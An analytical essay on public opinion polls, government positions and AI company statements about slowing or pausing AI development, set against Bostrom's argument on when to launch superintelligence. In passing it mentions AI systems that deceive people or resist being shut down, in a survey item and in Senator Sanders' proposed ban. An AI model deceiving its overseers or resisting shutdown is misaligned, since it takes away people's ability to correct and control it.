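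Only 6 percent of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely. Indifference to future people could explain this only if these voters expect extinction to be far off. They may also use "likely" loosely or doubt that politicians can prevent extinction.

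### What people are afraid of

When people explain their worries about AI in their own words, they mention harm to human abilities and relationships more often than extinction. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* found that 57 percent of adults rated AI's risks to society as high. Asked for their main reason, 27 percent of this group said that AI would erode human abilities and relationships, for example by making people lazy. Another 18 percent mentioned misinformation, and 17 percent doubted that people could control AI. Loss of control was therefore the main reason for about one adult in ten, and some of them meant that regulation was too slow rather than that AI would kill everyone.

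Some of these worries are about the next generation. One teacher told Pew that adults who remember a world without AI must "pass the torch" to children. YouGov found that 79 percent of Americans were concerned about technology's effects on children's development, almost twice as many as were concerned about it ending the human race. But these children are already alive or soon will be, so people can worry about them without giving any weight to distant generations.

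Americans' goals for AI policy show a similar mixture. About eight in ten told the Associated Press and NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important goal for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) includes an interview with Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose biggest worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which robots set out to kill everyone. Both worries are reasons to say that AI is developing too fast, but only the second concerns humanity's future.

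The Quinnipiac poll also found that 52 percent of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own.

A more direct test is to ask people about extinction alongside other possible reasons. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Respondents were given a description of superintelligence, called "superhuman AI", and asked whether various risks were good reasons not to develop it. The table shows the results from the institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) for all respondents and for those who knew most and least about what AI could already do.

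| Reason not to develop superhuman AI | All adults | High knowledge | Low knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential extinction of humanity | 66% | 79% | 48% |
| AI becoming impossible to control | 66% | 77% | 52% |
| Power concentrated in whoever creates it | 65% | 75% | 48% |
| AI replacing human decision-making | 65% | 75% | 49% |
| AI improving beyond human intervention | 64% | 75% | 52% |
| Transformation of society and values | 61% | 66% | 50% |

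Extinction would be incomparably worse than the other outcomes on the impersonal standard, and much worse even if only living people count. Yet almost as many people objected to a concentration of power, or to changes in human values, as to extinction. This suggests that many people distrust superhuman AI in general and agree with most objections to it. It doesn't prove that they considered the outcomes equally bad, because each person could call every risk a good reason to object.

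People who scored high on the knowledge test distinguished a little more between the risks. However, some questions were about whether AI can already deceive people or act to avoid being shut down, and "yes" counted as correct, so the high scorers may include many people who were already alarmed about AI.

### What people would give up

Almost everyone wants safety if they give up nothing for it, so poll questions that include a trade-off are more useful. Pollsters have usually asked people to weigh safety against national advantage. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 poll that asked voters to choose between a careful approach that manages potential risks to the United States and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September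 2026 that offered a similar choice.

In the same month, the research firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico. It asked whether AI was already good enough that developers should pause to reduce the risks, or whether they should continue to gain major benefits. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives the American results, and Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the range for all six countries.

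| Poll | Cautious option | Other option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, US voters | Develop AI carefully | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% to 20% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, US adults | Ensure AI is safe and responsible | Stay ahead of the rest of the world | 73% to 23% |
| Politico, US adults | Pause to reduce risks | Continue, for major benefits | 48% to 31% |
| Politico, six countries | Pause to reduce risks | Continue, for major benefits | 45–51% to 31–40% |

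Respondents favored caution in every poll, but by a much smaller margin in the Politico poll. One reason may be that cures and prosperity appeal to people more than beating China does. Another may be that a pause definitely requires a sacrifice, while "careful" development might require giving up very little. In the United States, 63 percent thought there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 48 percent chose the pause, so at least 15 percent saw such a risk and didn't choose it. They may want rules instead. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* describes an advocacy group's poll in which voters preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66 to 21 percent.

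Many people want both slower AI development and a strong national position. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30 percent thought AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent thought they should slow down. But according to *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a report by the Egyptian news outlet El Balad, 69 percent also said it was important to compete with China, so at least 46 percent of the Americans polled held both views. The two are compatible if China slows down as well, or if the American lead is large enough that the US could give up some of it to work on safety.

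Medical progress is the most important benefit in Bostrom's argument. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few Americans want to stop AI completely because of hopes for medical and scientific breakthroughs and competition from China. But people seem less enthusiastic about the enormous lifespans in Bostrom's model. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 83 percent said that curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts. Only 58 percent said that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 22 percent called it a bad one. The two questions concerned different systems, so the gap may partly reflect fear of the more powerful one. But if many people don't want to live for centuries, they have much less to gain from an early launch than Bostrom assumes.

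None of these questions stated how many patients would die during a delay, or asked people to weigh those patients against people not yet conceived. The questions mostly presented foreigners as competitors, and even the cautious option in the Fox News poll mentioned only risks to the United States. However, Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report, says that majorities in several countries in the Politico survey accepted that their country might fall behind if this made AI safer. They may prefer their own country to be safe rather than first, so their answers don't necessarily show concern for foreigners.

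Americans seem willing to involve the rest of the world in decisions about AI. When the Future of Life Institute polled them on who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, international scientific organisations were among the most popular answers. This may show respect for scientists more than concern for the foreigners who would die if an AI launch went wrong.

### Are older people in more of a hurry?

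Comparing age groups partly tests whether people are thinking of their own lives. If they are, older people should want an earlier launch, as Bostrom expects. Someone who counts all future lives equally has no reason to change their mind with age.

Polls conflict on how age relates to views about the pace of AI. In the September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, people under 30 were more worried than people over 60 about the pace of AI. Fox News also found more support for a slower pace among voters under 30, and more support for speed among those 65 and over. But the Future of Life Institute found that people who thought developers should never build superhuman AI, or should build it only after confirming its safety, were older than average, and those who wanted development to continue as usual or faster were younger. CBS News found no close link with age.

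Even a consistent age gap would have other explanations. Young people have more of their careers ahead of them, for example, so they have more to lose if AI takes their jobs. A better test would be to tell people that a successful launch might cure ageing and ask how long they would wait.

The results for parents are no clearer, as the Fox News poll doesn't show that having children makes people more cautious about AI. Majorities of every group favoured caution, but fathers were more likely than mothers to choose speed, just as men were more likely than women to do so. If people wanted caution mainly for their children's sake, one would expect it from fathers as well as mothers.

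### What governments say

President Trump opposes slowing AI because, he says, China would gain an advantage, and he rejected a proposal to ban superintelligence on the grounds that America should lead. He names only America as the beneficiary and measures its success by its position relative to China. In this argument, he leaves out the risk to people in other countries and gives no weight to humanity's long-term future.

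Trump's government may not be following the living-citizens standard, because most citizens want a different policy. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In late September, Trump and about twenty technology executives agreed on voluntary measures, including independent evaluations of AI models, without any new binding federal rules. A government can serve its citizens' interests while ignoring their opinions, perhaps because it believes that falling behind China would hurt them more than an accident would. But its policy then depends on a belief that could be wrong.

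The proposal that Trump rejected came from Senator Bernie Sanders, who announced it in September with Representative Greg Casar. Common Dreams reports that it would halt the development of "advanced" AI until a new federal regulator sets safety rules. It would also ban "superintelligent" systems that can surpass human thinking and resist attempts to shut them down.

The proposal's temporary halt could easily serve people now alive, since Bostrom's model often recommends one. Its permanent ban seems to cover only systems that can resist being shut down, so it might still allow a superintelligence that people could control. If so, the ban would also be compatible with counting only living people. A permanent ban on all superintelligence would be much harder to defend on Bostrom's assumptions, because it would give up centuries of life for everyone. Its supporters would have to doubt those benefits,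 expect a launch to be almost certainly fatal, or care about something besides living people's lifespans.

In Europe, the warnings from AI developers seem to have changed what leaders say. The European Union had spent most of the previous year trying to catch up in AI, but in September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, joined the calls for a pause. She argued that if the people developing the technology were clear about the danger, Europe should be too, and invited the main AI laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts. This change of position after new warnings suggests that European leaders do weigh the risk to human life, and had previously thought it smaller. It doesn't show whose lives they weigh, and a speech is a weaker commitment than a law. In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was still working out a response.

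The Chinese government has appealed more directly to humanity as a whole. In its Global AI Governance Initiative, launched in October 2023, it said that AI governance affects the future of humanity and is a task for all countries. It called on countries to work together to prevent terrorists and criminal groups from misusing AI, and objected to countries obstructing one another's AI development. The objection also serves China's own interests, since American export controls limit its access to advanced chips. A government can therefore appeal to humanity when it mainly wants to help its own citizens or companies.

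In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A nuclear war would kill both countries' own citizens, and neither government agreed to delay AI development or make any other obvious sacrifice. The agreement is therefore weak evidence of how much weight either government gives to foreigners or future people.

### What AI companies say

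AI companies have given reasons for both speed and caution. Supporters of fast development point to higher productivity and quicker scientific discovery. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown to make future models safer, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also favoured controlling the pace. Company leaders also said that government regulation needed time to catch up.

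People can favor caution without counting later generations. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade at more than 10 percent. A 10 percent chance of killing everyone now alive amounts to about 800 million expected deaths, which is reason enough to be careful. In Bostrom's model, a 10 percent risk is low enough to launch AI if the risk is falling by a tenth each year, but not if it is halving each year. So a company could support a pause for the sake of people alive today just because it expects rapid progress on safety.

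Companies also have commercial reasons both to speed AI up and to slow it down. A leading company loses customers if it pauses alone, but a slowdown that binds everyone could protect its lead. A company that loses money by pausing alone therefore gives better evidence of sincere concern than one that calls for everyone to slow down, though it could be pausing to avoid lawsuits or regulation.

### How to tell the explanations apart

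A government might race because it wants benefits for its citizens, because it fears a rival, or because AI companies have influence over it. At present these motives lead to the same policy, but they would lead to different ones if the rival agreed to slow down and inspectors could confirm it. The table shows what we would then expect from a government with each motive, and from a government that cared equally about everyone alive.

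| Main motive | Response to a verified slowdown by the rival | Sharing medical benefits abroad | Binding safety rules for all domestic companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits for citizens | Slow down only if citizens gain more from safety than they lose by waiting | Share if it is cheap or brings something in return | Accept if the rules benefit citizens |
| Fear of a rival | Slow down too | Share with allies, but perhaps not the rival | Accept once the rival has similar rules |
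| Company interests | Carry on, unless companies prefer a pause | Sell to whoever can pay | Resist, unless the rules protect existing companies |
| Equal concern for everyone alive | Slow down if living people everywhere gain on balance | Share widely | Accept if the rules help people anywhere |

Real governments have mixed motives, so their behaviour won't match any row exactly. But a government that refused a reliable agreement would struggle to explain why it still cited China as its reason for speeding AI. Verification matters because a government that fears its rival has good reason to refuse a promise it can't check.

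The main difficulty with voters is distinguishing their fear of extinction from their fear of dying. Pollsters could describe two AI disasters, one that kills everyone now and one that lets everyone live a normal lifespan but leaves them unable to have children, and ask how many years people would delay a launch to prevent each. People who care only about avoiding death would delay much longer to prevent the first. People who want humanity to continue would also accept a long delay to prevent the second, but so would some people who want children themselves. Asking about a disaster in 500 years would remove that motive.

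The question should also mention the people who would die during a delay. At today's death rate, roughly 620 million people would die in ten years, and a successful superintelligence might have prevented many of those deaths. Pollsters could vary whether those people are compatriots or foreigners, and how much the delay reduces the risk. The question would still be hypothetical, but it would be about the choice that Bostrom describes.
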